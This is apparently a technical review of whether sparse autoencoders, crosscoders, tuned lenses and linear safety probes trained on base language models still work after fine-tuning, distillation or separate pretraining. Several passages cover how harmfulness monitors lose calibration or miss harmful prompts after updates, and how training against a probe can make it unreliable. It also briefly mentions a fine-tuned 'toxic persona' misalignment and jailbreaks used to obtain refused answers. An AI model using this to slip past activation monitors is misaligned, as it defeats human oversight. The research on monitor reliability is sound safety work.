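*Llama Scope* (2024) provides SAEs trained on every layer of the base Llama-3.1-8B model. When applied to the Instruct version on 4,000 chat histories, they showed no significant degradation except at the last layer. This exception is consistent with the finding that post-training changes late layers most.

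At layer 15, the added loss was 0.162 on the base model and 0.090 on the Instruct model. *Llama Scope* cautions against reading the lower loss as a better fit, because the base model was tested on ordinary text and the Instruct model on chats, where predictions may be more robust to errors in the activations. A fair test would compare, on the same chats, the base SAE with an SAE trained on the Instruct model.

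### Where base SAEs fail, and a cheap repair

The table above leaves out the less than 1 percent of tokens whose activations have unusually large norms, including the marker that opens a text and some line breaks. Including them lowered the variance explained by the base SAE from 60.9 to 32.2 percent on Mistral's chat model and from 59.2 to −160 percent on Qwen's. A negative figure means that the reconstruction is worse than always guessing the average activation. Errors on these tokens can also affect the rest of the text, because later layers use these tokens' activations when processing other tokens.

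The failure on Gemma v1 2B is more serious because it occurred even without the outliers. The base SAE raised the chat model's loss from 3.13 to 10.12. An SAE trained on the chat model worked well, so the chat model's activations were still suitable for an SAE. The base SAE probably failed because the chat model's weights are unusually far from the base model's.

Two more fine-tuned versions of these models show the same contrast. The activations of a Mistral-7B model fine-tuned on maths had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with those of its base. The base SAE's explained variance fell from 68 to 58 percent, but its added loss hardly changed, from 0.15 to 0.16. For a Gemma v1 2B chat model further fine-tuned on Python code, the average cosine similarity was 0.67, and the added loss rose from 0.51 to 4.21.

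This supports the preserved-representation assumption over the origin hypothesis, because all of these models learned from text and the SAEs failed on the ones that had changed most from the base model. But the failures all come from one model family, which may be unusual in other ways.

When a base SAE doesn't work well on a fine-tuned model, a little more training can often fix it. Researchers trained Mistral's base SAE on another 5 million tokens of the chat model's activations, including the outliers. Its explained variance rose from 32.2 to 65.4 percent, compared with 69.4 percent for an SAE trained from scratch on 800 million tokens. For Qwen, 2.5 million tokens raised explained variance from −160 to 74.2 percent, compared with 76.2 percent from scratch. The researchers didn't try this on Gemma v1, where the base SAE needed it most, or check whether the retrained SAEs' features were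 as easy to interpret.

### New text and new weights

A base SAE may do badly on a chat model because the weights have changed or because the text has. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, separated the two effects. They trained SAEs at three depths in six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, using web text. They then measured unexplained variance (FVU) in three settings and took the differences:

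effect of text = FVU(base model, chats) − FVU(base model, web text)

effect of weights = FVU(chat model, chats) − FVU(base model, chats)

Changing the text raised FVU by about 5 percent, and changing the weights added another 2 to 3 percent. Most of the total 7 to 8 percent degradation would therefore have occurred without fine-tuning. Base SAEs were also about 9 percent worse than SAEs trained on the chat models, even though the chat SAEs were trained on only a quarter as many tokens.

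The Qwen2.5 models were an exception, with very little degradation in any setting. Galichin and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of conversation in the base models' training data. If they are right, how well an SAE works on a chat model depends partly on whether the base model was trained on similar text.

The change in weights alone can have an effect larger than 2 to 3 percent. On the same Pile text, the base SAE in the earlier test explained 68.1 percent of the variance in Mistral's base model and 60.9 percent in its chat model, a loss of 7 percentage points. For Qwen1.5-0.5B the loss was 15 points.

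### Whether features keep their meaning

An SAE can reconstruct a chat model's activations well and still mislead someone who relies on feature labels from the base model. Galichin and colleagues argue that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features are active, which they call feature drift.

They ran the same web text through each base model and its chat version and selected tokens whose two activations had a cosine below 0.9. These made up 13.0, 17.1 and 12.7 percent of tokens at the early, middle and late layers, taking the median across models. On these tokens they computed the explained ratio

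ER = ‖h′ − SAE(h′)‖² / ‖h′ − h‖²

where h is the base model's activation, h′ is the chat model's, and both squared distances are averages over tokens. A ratio below 1 means that the SAE's reconstruction is closer to the chat activation than the base activation is. The results ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so similarity between the two models can't be the whole reason that base SAEs transfer.

This standard is lenient for the tokens whose activations moved furthest. If both activations have length 1 and cosine *c*, the squared distance between them is 2 − 2*c*. At a cosine of 0.9, the squared distance is 0.2, and an explained ratio of 0.5 means the SAE misses a tenth of the activation's squared length. At a cosine of 0.5, the squared distance is 1, and the same ratio means it misses half of the squared length.

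The second measure, the intersection ratio, is the overlap between the features active in the two models, and it ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. These SAEs keep 100 features active, so the two models shared about 18 to 67 of them. Galichin and colleagues take this overlap, together with the good reconstruction, to show that the chat model represents its text with a different selection of old concepts.

That conclusion is plausible but goes a little beyond the evidence. Overlap can exaggerate drift. Also, an SAE with 65,536 directions for activations of a few thousand numbers can often approximate a new direction by combining old ones, even if the model doesn't use those old concepts.

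Their case study of refusal in Gemma 2 2B shows the practical risk. They ranked features by how much more active each was on harmful instructions than on harmless ones, first in the base model and then in the chat model. Only 5 of the top 64 features were on both lists. Someone who had used the base model to choose features for detecting harmful requests would have been watching mostly the wrong ones in the chat model. (Part of the difference may be due to formatting, since the chat model saw the instructions inside its chat template and the base model saw them as plain text.)

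Old features also only partly accounted for refusal. Galichin and colleagues took the difference between the chat model's average activations on harmful and harmless instructions and tried to rebuild it from the 64 features on the chat model's list. The best combination had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with this difference, so it captured about a quarter of the difference's squared length.

On ordinary text, features can be much more stable. In the maths version of Mistral-7B, the token-by-token activity of 1,000 sampled features had an average correlation of 0.96 with their activity in the base model. In the Python version of Gemma v1 2B, the average was 0.39. Labels from a base model may therefore stay accurate on the kind of text used to create them but fail on the behaviour that fine-tuning changed. Researchers can check this with fairly little effort by rereading the passages on which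 a feature is most active in the fine-tuned model.

### Features that only the chat model has

An SAE trained on the base model has no direction for a concept that first appeared during fine-tuning. Training a second SAE on the chat model and comparing the two dictionaries doesn't solve this, because SAEs differ even when only the random seed changes. Crosscoders avoid the problem by learning one list of features for both models. A feature whose direction has almost zero length in the base model looks like a new concept, and early crosscoder studies reported many such features.

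Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that most such features in Gemma 2 2B were artefacts. The usual training penalty for a feature with activity f is proportional to

f (‖d(base)‖ + ‖d(chat)‖)

where d(base) and d(chat) are its directions in the two models. This creates two problems.

The first is that the penalty can erase a weak feature. Suppose that a concept contributes 1.0 to the chat model's activations and 0.1 to the base model's. With f = 1 and a penalty weight of 0.2, the crosscoder chooses the length x of the base direction to minimise

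(0.1 − x)² + 0.2x

The minimum for the base model is at x = 0, while the same calculation for the chat model gives a length of 0.9. The feature therefore appears to exist only in the chat model, although the base model has it too. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage.

The crosscoder can also split a concept that both models share into two features, one for each model. A single shared feature with directions of length 1 adds f(1 + 1) = 2f to the penalty. Two separate features add f + f, which is the same amount, so the penalty does not favor the shared feature. Minder and colleagues found pairs of supposedly model-specific features that pointed in exactly the same direction (a cosine of 1).

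To detect both problems, they took each supposedly new feature and found the multiple β of it that best fitted the base model's activations:

β(base) = the β that minimises Σ ‖β f d(chat) − h(base)‖²

They did the same for the chat model and divided β(base) by β(chat). A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. They also applied the test separately to the part of the base activation that the crosscoder reconstructs and the part it misses, which distinguishes split features from erased ones. Most of the 3,176 features that the standard crosscoder had classified as chat-only failed the test.

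A crosscoder that keeps only the most active features, and doesn't penalize the length of their directions, largely avoided these errors. Most of the chat-only features it found were genuine. They responded to false statements by the user, questions about the model's own experiences, and different reasons for refusing, among other things. Minder and colleagues found similar effects in Llama 3 chat models and in models trained by reinforcement learning for reasoning and medical knowledge.

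Fine-tuning creates some features that an SAE trained on the base model would lack, though fewer than researchers first thought. About 40 percent of the chat-only features were active mainly on template tokens, which mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends in a conversation.

The crosscoders may also have missed much of what makes the chat model behave differently. When Minder and colleagues added all of the crosscoder's changes to the base model's activations and ran the result through the rest of the chat model, the gap to the chat model's predictions (measured by KL divergence) shrank by 59 percent over full responses. Transplanting only the part of the chat activation that the crosscoder had failed to reconstruct reduced the gap slightly more.

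An SAE trained on a base model can still be useful for studying fine-tuning. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on part of the pre-training data of OpenAI's GPT-4o. They applied it to the post-trained model before and after further fine-tuning on bad advice, which had made the model malicious on unrelated questions. By comparing the features' average activity before and after, they found a "toxic persona" feature. Adding its direction to the original model's activations made that model malicious too, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models' activations reduced the malicious behavior.

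This is stronger evidence than good reconstruction because it shows that a feature learned from pre-training data can have a causal role in fine-tuned models. But Wang and colleagues selected their final ten features for having such effects, so the result doesn't show how many of the other features kept their meaning, or whether the SAE missed something new.

### Tuned lenses

Vicuna 13B is a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA 13B. Belrose and colleagues tested their hybrid lens, which uses affine maps copied from LLaMA, on Vicuna and compared it with a lens trained directly on Vicuna. They fitted both lenses on web text.

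On web text, the transferred lens's KL divergence from Vicuna's final output was at most 0.3 bits per byte higher than that of a lens trained on Vicuna, and on conversations from a chat dataset there was no significant difference. The transferred lens also did much better than Vicuna's own logit lens, which uses no learned maps. Belrose and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning barely affected the representations that the lens uses.

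They also moved lenses between layers of a single model, Pythia 12B. A lens fitted at one layer usually worked at nearby layers with only a modest increase in loss. The increase tended to be smaller the more similar the two layers' covariance matrices were (rank correlation −0.78). These matrices describe how the coordinates of the activations vary together. If the same relationship holds between models, comparing covariances would be a quick first check before reusing a lens on a fine-tuned model.

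A tuned lens may work on a fine-tuned model more easily than an SAE does, since it only has to predict the next token and can ignore the parts of an activation that don't affect that prediction. We can therefore learn little about those parts from its success. The test also covers only one pair of models, and Vicuna was not trained to write long reasoning before it answers.

### Base SAEs on reasoning models

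In *SAEPO*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of transfer to a model trained by reinforcement learning. They trained an SAE on web text with Qwen3-1.7B-Base and kept the SAE frozen while they trained the model on maths or programming. This test is stricter than Fixed-SAE Track, whose SAE had also learned from later checkpoints.

Before reinforcement learning, the cosine similarity between activations and their sparse autoencoder reconstructions was 0.957 on maths and 0.952 on code. Zhao and colleagues report that it stayed high afterwards, and that the 1,000 most important features before and after training overlapped substantially. This is good evidence that the autoencoder transfers without retraining over a short run of reinforcement learning. However, a high cosine similarity can hide important changes, so explained variance or a splice test would have been more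 informative.

They also used the SAE during training. Ordinary GRPO gives every token in a solution the same credit. Their method compares each token's features with those of tokens in other solutions to the same problem, and gives the token more credit if its features are more like those from correct solutions than those from incorrect ones. Average accuracy on six maths benchmarks was 38.7 percent, compared with 35.6 percent for ordinary GRPO. The frozen features evidently carried some useful information throughout the run, although features can help training without being meaningful to people.

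An SAE trained on the base model's own maths solutions raised the average further, to 40.1 percent. The difference is small and some of the benchmarks have few problems, but it is consistent with Galichin and colleagues' finding that the choice of text matters. Transfer was also easier in this experiment because the run lasted only 250 steps and a KL penalty kept the model's outputs near those of the starting model.

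The evidence on trace distillation is less direct. In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was trained on R1's written reasoning. They used transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict the output of an MLP (the part of each layer that processes every token separately) from its input. They trained these transcoders to approximate only the difference between the two models' MLPs.

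The adapters were faithful to the distilled model's internal computation and next-token predictions, and they reproduced its long responses. This suggests that researchers could keep their tools for the base model and add a smaller one to capture what distillation changed. But Hu and colleagues fitted the adapters to the distilled model, so this result doesn't show that a base SAE would work on that model unchanged.

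Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* describes SAEs trained on DeepSeek-R1 itself. The company reports that R1 seemed qualitatively different from non-reasoning models and that steering it required new insights. This is a reason to doubt that older methods carry over unchanged, but it concerns steering more than reconstruction. Goodfire's success in training SAEs on R1 also doesn't show how well an SAE trained on R1's base model would have worked on R1.

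Researchers also disagree about whether reasoning training creates new features. Some SAE comparisons have found reasoning-related features in reasoning models but not in their base models. But Galichin and colleagues cite work that found that a base model already had a direction for backtracking (abandoning a line of reasoning to try another), which the model learned to use during reasoning training. Given Minder and colleagues' results, a feature's absence from a learned dictionary is weak evidence that the model lacks the concept.

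Existing models allow a better test. *Llama Scope*'s SAEs were trained on Llama-3.1-8B, the same base model DeepSeek used to make DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Researchers could apply these SAEs to both models on the same reasoning text, which would separate the effect of distillation from the effect of unfamiliar text. They could also train new SAEs on the distilled model as an upper bound on performance.

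## Do linear probes survive distillation and instruction tuning?

A linear probe should tolerate more change than an SAE because it reads only one direction. Tsatsos tested this most directly, using models distilled from written reasoning. Probes trained on the base models separated harmful from harmless requests about as well in the distilled models, even though the direction that distinguishes the two had rotated by more than 30 degrees. Other studies show that probes for some properties transfer less well than probes for harmfulness, and that a probe can still rank requests correctly while producing many more false alarms.

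### Four base models and eight successors

Tsatsos started with four base models: Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B. DeepSeek made a successor to each by trace distillation from R1, and each base model's own developer made another by instruction tuning.

Tsatsos trained the probes to distinguish safe from unsafe prompts in XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe requests that use the same alarming words. For example, "How can I kill a Python process?" is safe and "How can I kill a person?" is unsafe. Tsatsos averaged the activations of each prompt's last eight tokens at one layer and fitted a logistic regression to the averages. The prompts fell into eight groups by type. Tsatsos trained each probe on seven groups and tested it on the eighth, so its training data never included the type of prompt it was tested on.

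Tsatsos computed a "safety direction" for each model by subtracting the average activation on safe prompts from the average on unsafe ones. The rotation is the angle between the base model's safety direction and the successor's.

| Successor | Rotation | Base probe on base model (AUC) | Base probe on successor (AUC) | Refitted probe on successor (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled from Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 34.9° | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 |
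| Distilled from Llama-3.1-8B | 35.1° | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 |
| Distilled from Qwen2.5-14B | 31.2° | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 |
| Distilled from Qwen2.5-32B | 30.5° | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 |
| Instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 33.6° | 0.878 | 0.872 | 0.899 |
| Instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B | 24.2° | 0.908 | 0.925 | 0.948 |
| Instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-14B | 17.4° | 0.899 | 0.926 | 0.951 |
| Instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-32B | 17.1° | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.948 |

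The change in AUC ranged from −0.011 to +0.027 and had no clear relation to the angle. Tsatsos also built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", and distillation rotated most of them about as much as it rotated the safety direction.

The result held on prompts from another source, OR-Bench, which contains 1,319 prompts that sound harmful but are benign and 655 that are toxic. The AUC of the base probes changed by between −0.015 and +0.053 on these prompts. However, the refitted probes did better on the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, with AUCs of 0.752 and 0.815, about 0.06 higher than the base probes on the same models. Instruction tuning had made the two classes easier to tell apart, and the base probes captured only part of the improvement.

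### Why a 30-degree rotation costs so little

Suppose that a probe's scores for safe prompts follow a bell curve, that its scores for unsafe prompts follow another of the same width, and that the two averages are *d* standard deviations apart. Then

AUC = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The √2 is there because the AUC depends on the difference between two random scores, which varies √2 times as much as one score does. With d = 2, the AUC is Φ(1.41), or 0.92.

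Suppose the safety direction rotates by 30 degrees while the noise along the probe stays the same. The probe measures only the part of the class difference along its own direction, so d falls to 2 × cos 30° = 1.73. The probe keeps 87 percent of the separation, and the AUC falls only to Φ(1.22), or 0.89. The 90-degree rotation in the earlier toy model leaves cos 90° = 0 of the separation, and the AUC drops to 0.5.

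Tsatsos converted each AUC back into a separation and divided the base probe's separation by the refitted probe's. After distillation, the base probes kept 0.88 to 0.98 of the available separation, more than the 0.82 to 0.86 that the angles predicted. Tsatsos suggests that part of the rotation was into directions that the probe ignores.

An example with two coordinates shows how that could work. In the base model, the average unsafe prompt differs from the average safe one by (2, 0), and the probe reads only the first coordinate. The safety direction can then rotate by 30 degrees in several ways:

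| What changes in the successor | Class difference | Noise in each coordinate | Base probe AUC | Refitted probe AUC | Separation kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The difference turns without growing | (1.73, 1.00) | 1 and 1 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| The classes also come to differ in the second coordinate | (2.00, 1.15) | 1 and 1 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| The same, but the second coordinate is noisy | (2.00, 1.15) | 1 and 3 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

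When the classes gain a difference in the second coordinate, the base probe performs as well as before because the first coordinate is just as informative. But it captures only 87 percent of what is available, since a refitted probe can also use the new difference. If the second coordinate is noisy, refitting helps little, and the base probe captures nearly all of what is available.

The measurements look like a mixture of these cases. The base probes' AUC hardly changed, and a probe refitted on the successor always scored higher than the base probe had on the base model. The evidence that the probes kept more separation than predicted from the angle is weaker, because it consists of four averages with wide intervals, and two of the four probes kept slightly less than predicted after instruction tuning. Tsatsos calls the pattern exploratory.

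### Distilled models had changed, but reinforcement-learning models had not

A probe's survival means little unless the model has changed. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos compared each model's activations on the XSTest prompts with those of its base. For the distilled models, the average cosine similarity ranged from 0.79 (an angle of 38 degrees) to 0.96. For models from SimpleRL-Zoo, a public collection trained from the same bases by reinforcement learning alone, it was at least 0.9998 (about 1 degree).

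The base probes' AUC shifted by at most 0.002 on these barely changed models, which Tsatsos left out of the main study. The models' small drift fits the earlier evidence that on-policy training moves activations less than imitation does. It also makes distillation on another model's writing the harder test, and the probes still worked after that distillation.

This supports the preserved-representation assumption, but it doesn't show which part of the models' shared history preserved the representations, because every successor started with its base model's weights and was then trained on more text.

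### How much of this is about harmfulness?

A probe that mainly detects alarming words should transfer easily, because any successor must still represent those words. Tsatsos therefore trained classifiers on the text of the prompts alone. The best one, which counted short sequences of characters, reached an AUC of 0.728 on XSTest, well below the 0.878 to 0.931 of the base probes. On OR-Bench it reached 0.640, compared with 0.669 to 0.840 for the probes, and for Llama-3.1-8B the margin was only 0.03.

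At their default threshold, the base probes flagged 29 to 42 percent of OR-Bench's benign but alarming prompts, but at most 3 percent of ordinary instructions. So they respond partly to whether a request sounds harmful. The signal that transferred mixes real harmfulness with the appearance of it, and the proportions can't be determined from the study.

The reported confidence intervals for the averages are also too narrow, because any two of the eight test rounds share six of their seven training groups, so their results aren't independent. Even these intervals include a loss of up to 0.045 on one distilled model. An average can also hide a failure on one kind of request. When Tsatsos fixed the layer in advance, the base probe lost only 0.019 on average on the distilled Llama model but 0.125 on prompts about historical events.

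### Other properties are more fragile

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) got much less reassuring results. Duan trained probes for four properties on Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then fine-tuned the models with LoRA, a low-compute method that leaves the original weights fixed and trains small matrices to add to them. The probes' AUC fell by 0.05 or more in 43 to 54 percent of cases, depending on the LoRA variant.

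How often the AUC fell this much depended heavily on the property being probed. Across all the updates, including some that only compressed the model and did little harm, it happened in 57 percent of cases for a probe that detects personal information, 36 percent for one that detects harmful prompts, and 8 percent for one trained on XSTest. Tsatsos used the same XSTest prompts, so the encouraging result concerns the most stable of Duan's four properties.

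Surprisingly, small LoRA runs did more damage than distillation on 800,000 samples. This may be partly because Duan read a single token at six fixed layers, while Tsatsos averaged eight tokens and chose the best layer. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, also chose the best layer for their probes for harmful prompts. At that layer, the AUC never changed by more than 0.0058 in 18 tests on public model updates, but at other layers it fell by as much as 0.106. Choosing the layer carefully would probably lead to smaller losses than Duan's.

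In Duan's experiments, the information usually survived. Probes refitted on the updated models recovered a median of 98 percent of the lost AUC. In a follow-up test, Duan also repaired all 111 damaged probes with a linear map fitted on unlabelled prompts, although a probe counted as repaired if it regained half of its lost AUC or reached an AUC above 0.70.

Duan also found that probes on the model's response lost more AUC (0.082) than probes on the prompt (0.030), though the comparison covers only 12 cases, none from a reasoning model. But an overseer would most want to monitor the reasoning a model generates, which is what distillation trains it to write. The prompts in XSTest may therefore be an easy case.

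### Answers that a chat model refuses to give

Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, studied a different kind of property, the answer a model would give to a question it has learned to refuse. They asked base versions of Gemma 2 and Yi for numbers such as the average IQ in a country, then trained probes to predict those answers from the models' activations on a neutral sentence that only named the country. The chat versions normally refuse such questions, so the researchers got their answers with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around refusals.

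On many questions, probes trained on the base model predicted the chat model's answers from its activations about as well as probes trained on the chat model did. They often did worse on questions about political figures and invented names. In many of these cases, the probes trained on the chat model also did poorly. The base-model probes' failures are hard to interpret because instruction tuning may have changed the answers as well as the activations.

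The direction that controls refusal seems to transfer less well. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reports that post-training changes this direction, and that the base model's version has only a limited effect on post-trained models. This can be consistent with the results on harmful requests, because changing a model's behaviour along a direction is a stricter test than reading a property from it, and because post-training is meant to change refusal.

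### Truth probes on models with altered beliefs

In *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) trained truth probes on the activations of two chat models, Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.3-70B, using 1,600 true and false statements, such as translations and facts about cities. They then fine-tuned the models on about 40,000 synthetic documents that described an AI system with an unusual behaviour, such as a strong concern for animal welfare. Because they started with chat models, this tests whether a probe survives further training after instruction tuning.

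The unchanged probes' AUC on general true and false statements fell only slightly, from 1.00 to an average of 0.98 on Qwen3-14B and 0.96 on Llama-3.3-70B. Their AUC for separating real people, places and things from fictional and made-up ones fell from 0.84 to 0.65 on Qwen3-14B, but only to 0.82 on Llama-3.3-70B.

The probe may be less accurate after the fine-tuning because the model's beliefs changed, not because the probe failed. When Nutter and colleagues asked Qwen3-14B about the Tyrell Corporation, a company in the film *Blade Runner*, it gave a 3 percent probability that the company was real before the fine-tuning and 53 percent after. A probe that reads the model's beliefs accurately should then do worse against labels based on the real world.

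Results from a second fine-tuning method support this reading. Nutter and colleagues trained a weight change on the pretrained base model and added it to the chat model. Qwen3-14B was less confused about what was real than after direct fine-tuning (the figure for the Tyrell Corporation was 18 percent), and the probe's AUC was higher, at 0.75. If a refitted probe also scored about 0.65 on the directly fine-tuned model, the old probe would not be the cause of the lower AUC.

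### A stable ranking can hide an unstable alarm

A monitor needs a threshold above which it raises an alarm, but the AUC depends only on how the scores rank. Suppose a threshold sits 2.33 standard deviations above the average score of benign prompts, so that it flags 1 percent of them. If an update adds 1.3 standard deviations to every score, the AUC stays the same, but the threshold is now only 1.03 standard deviations above the average and flags 15 percent of benign prompts.

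Shire and Kim found a real case of almost this size. They set a probe's threshold to flag 1 percent of benign prompts on the base model Mistral-7B v0.1, then applied the probe to the instruction-tuned version. The false-alarm rate rose from 1.01 to 15.12 percent, while the AUC fell by only 0.0058. The share of harmful prompts the probe caught also rose, from 40 to 79 percent.

The opposite failure, missing harmful prompts, is more dangerous. When Shire and Kim moved another probe from version 0.1 to version 0.2 of Mistral-7B-Instruct, the share of harmful prompts it caught fell from 74 to 37 percent, while the AUC again barely changed (0.978 to 0.973).

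The false-alarm rate at least doubled in eight of nine tests that began with a base model. In a second set of nine tests, mostly of updates to models that were already instruction-tuned, it doubled in two and fell by more than half in one. The two sets also used different prompt formats, so the type of update may not explain the difference.

The content of the training data had a large effect on false alarms. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B v0.1 for 25 steps on each of several datasets. At the worst layer, the false-alarm rate was 1.6 times its target after training on general instructions and 21 times after training on a safety dataset. The procedure was the same, so knowing only that a model was fine-tuned is little help in predicting whether a threshold will hold. Similarity between the models' representations isn't a reliable guide either. Between Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, CKA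 was at least 0.993 at every layer tested, yet false alarms roughly tripled.

Tsatsos found the same problem after distillation. At the default threshold, the base probes flagged 38 to 68 percent of the benign but alarming OR-Bench prompts on the distilled models, up from 29 to 42 percent on the base models. An auditor who checked only the AUC would have missed this increase.

Thresholds are easy to repair. Shire and Kim ran 1,000 stored benign prompts through each updated model and moved the threshold so that it again flagged 1 percent of them. In the nine tests that began with a base model, this brought the false-alarm rate on other benign prompts back to within 2 percent of its target, without any new labels. The repair works only if the update has left the probe's ranking intact. That is much less safe to assume if developers have trained the model against the probe itself, because a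 monitor may stop being reliable once it becomes a training target (Wehner and Fritz, 2025, *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*).

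## Can a tool be carried between models pretrained separately?

The frozen probes that still worked after distillation and instruction tuning were all transferred between models that shared starting weights. When models are pretrained separately, an unchanged tool usually fails, even if the models learned much the same features, because each represents those features in its own coordinates. Fitting a map between the models' activations on ordinary sentences fixes most of this for probes that detect a property of the input. It helps less with SAEs and with probes that predict the model's own behaviour.

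### The same features in different coordinates

In the cleanest demonstration, *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) compared nine versions of the small model Pythia-70m with the same architecture and training text but different random seeds. An SAE trained on one version usually reconstructed another version's activations less accurately than guessing the average activation would. *Features of SAEs are universal*, a post on the same finding, reports average explained variances from −2.11 to 0.75, with negative values from the second layer onward.

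McCann then fitted a single rotation for each pair of versions and applied it to the other version's activations before running the SAE on them. The SAE's explained variance came within 0.025 of its value on the model it was trained on, so it had failed earlier only because the two versions' coordinates were different.

The rotations were as large as random ones. For any rotation R of a space with *d* dimensions,

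‖R − I‖² = 2*d* − 2 tr(R)

where I is the identity and tr adds up the diagonal entries. A random rotation has a trace close to zero, so its distance from the identity is about √(2*d*), or 32 for Pythia-70m's 512 dimensions. The fitted rotations matched this to within 0.1 percent.

One of McCann's other results is hard to reconcile with this. Before any rotation, the average feature in one SAE had a counterpart in the other with a cosine similarity of 0.91 to 0.93. A random rotation should have destroyed that match, since the best match for a given direction among 16,384 random directions in 512 dimensions typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.2. SAEs that start from the same random weights could produce such matches if their features stay near their starting points. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, suspect this problem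 in another study, whose Google SAEs all began from one seed. Checking how well an SAE reconstructs the other model's activations is therefore a safer test than matching directions.

### How Procrustes finds the rotation

With X and Y again holding the two models' centred activations on the same sentences, Procrustes looks for the orthogonal matrix R (a rotation, possibly with a reflection) that minimises ‖XR − Y‖². Since R doesn't change the length of any row,

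‖XR − Y‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 tr(RᵀXᵀY)

Only the last term depends on R, so the best R makes that trace as large as possible. The singular value decomposition writes XᵀY as UΣVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and Σ is diagonal with no negative entries. (This U is not the unembedding matrix.) The trace then equals tr(ZΣ), with Z = VᵀRᵀU. Z is also orthogonal, so none of its diagonal entries can exceed 1, and the trace is largest when Z is the identity. This gives

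R = UVᵀ

For example, suppose that four sentences have these centred activations:

| Sentence | First model | Second model | First model after rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | (0, 3) | (0, 2) |
| 2 | (−2, 0) | (0, −3) | (0, −2) |
| 3 | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| 4 | (0, −1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

XᵀY has the rows (0, 12) and (−2, 0). In its decomposition, U is the identity, Σ has 12 and 2 on its diagonal, and Vᵀ has the rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0). So R is the quarter turn that sends (x, y) to (−y, x), and a probe that reads (1, 0) in the first model should read (0, 1) in the second. The rotation doesn't fit perfectly because the second model also stretches one axis by half, which a rotation can't reproduce.

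### Probes carried between four model families

Alpman and Altun tested this on six models with 4 to 12 billion parameters: two Qwen models, two Gemma models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B. Each model can be the source or the target of a probe, which gives 30 ordered pairs. When two models' activations have different numbers of dimensions, the map is a rectangular version of R. The centred activations from 600 sentences vary in at most 599 directions, so the map discards any part of a probe that lies outside those directions.

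The simplest probes transferred best. A mean-shift probe sets w to the average activation of the positive examples minus the average of the negative ones. In the table, the share kept is (transferred AUC − 0.5) / (AUC of a probe trained on the target − 0.5). The AUCs cover the first 12 pairs. All figures are medians, so the shares can't be calculated exactly from the AUCs shown.

| Property of the prompt | Probe trained on target (AUC) | Transferred probe (AUC) | Share kept, first 12 pairs | Share kept, other 18 pairs |
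|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request (hh-rlhf) | 0.980 | 0.978 | 99.5% | 99.0% |
| Harmful request (XSTest) | 0.976 | 0.970 | 98.8% | 96.5% |
| Hard maths problem | 0.787 | 0.776 | 94.6% | 94.4% |
| True statement | 0.873 | 0.824 | 85.6% | 86.6% |

The probes responded to more than words. On another set of harmful requests, the transferred probes had an AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.76 for two classifiers given only the text.

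Despite the high percentages, the map is of little use to anyone who can label a few dozen prompts. A probe trained directly on the target needed at most 4 labelled examples to match the transferred probe on XSTest, 19 on hh-rlhf, 21 on true statements and 57 on maths problems.

A transferred probe can also work well without pointing in the same direction as the target model's own probe. On maths problems, the cosine between the two was about 0.13. Many different directions must separate hard problems from easy ones about equally well, so good transfer is weak evidence that two models represent a property in the same way.

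Logistic regression probes, the more usual kind, did worse after transfer than mean-shift probes. Their AUC was 0.91 on XSTest and 0.70 on maths problems, compared with 0.97 and 0.78. Logistic regression can put a lot of weight on directions in which activations vary little, and Alpman and Altun found that those directions matched worst between models. Some of the mismatch is specific to each source model, since averaging the probes mapped from several model families closed 38 to 46 percent of the remaining gap on XSTest, true statements and maths problems.

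### Why a closer fit can transfer worse

Alpman and Altun also tried more flexible maps, including neural networks and ridge regression, which fits an unrestricted linear map with a penalty on large coefficients. With 20,000 sentences, ridge regression explained 66 percent of the variance in new sentences, while a rotation with the best overall scale explained 41 percent. Yet the rotation had a higher AUC across the four properties, 0.891 compared with 0.870 for ridge regression. Its AUC was higher than that of every flexible map at every number of sentences they tried. The earlier comparison of single-language models found a similar trade-off in the search for matching sentences.

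When a direction in one model is only weakly related to anything in the other, a regression shrinks its prediction for that direction towards zero, because that minimises the average error. This adds almost no error on neutral sentences, because 97 percent of their variance lay in the quarter of directions that varied most. But about 40 percent of the squared length of the maths probe lay outside that quarter, and ridge regression shrank the quarter that varied least about seven times as much as the quarter that varied most.

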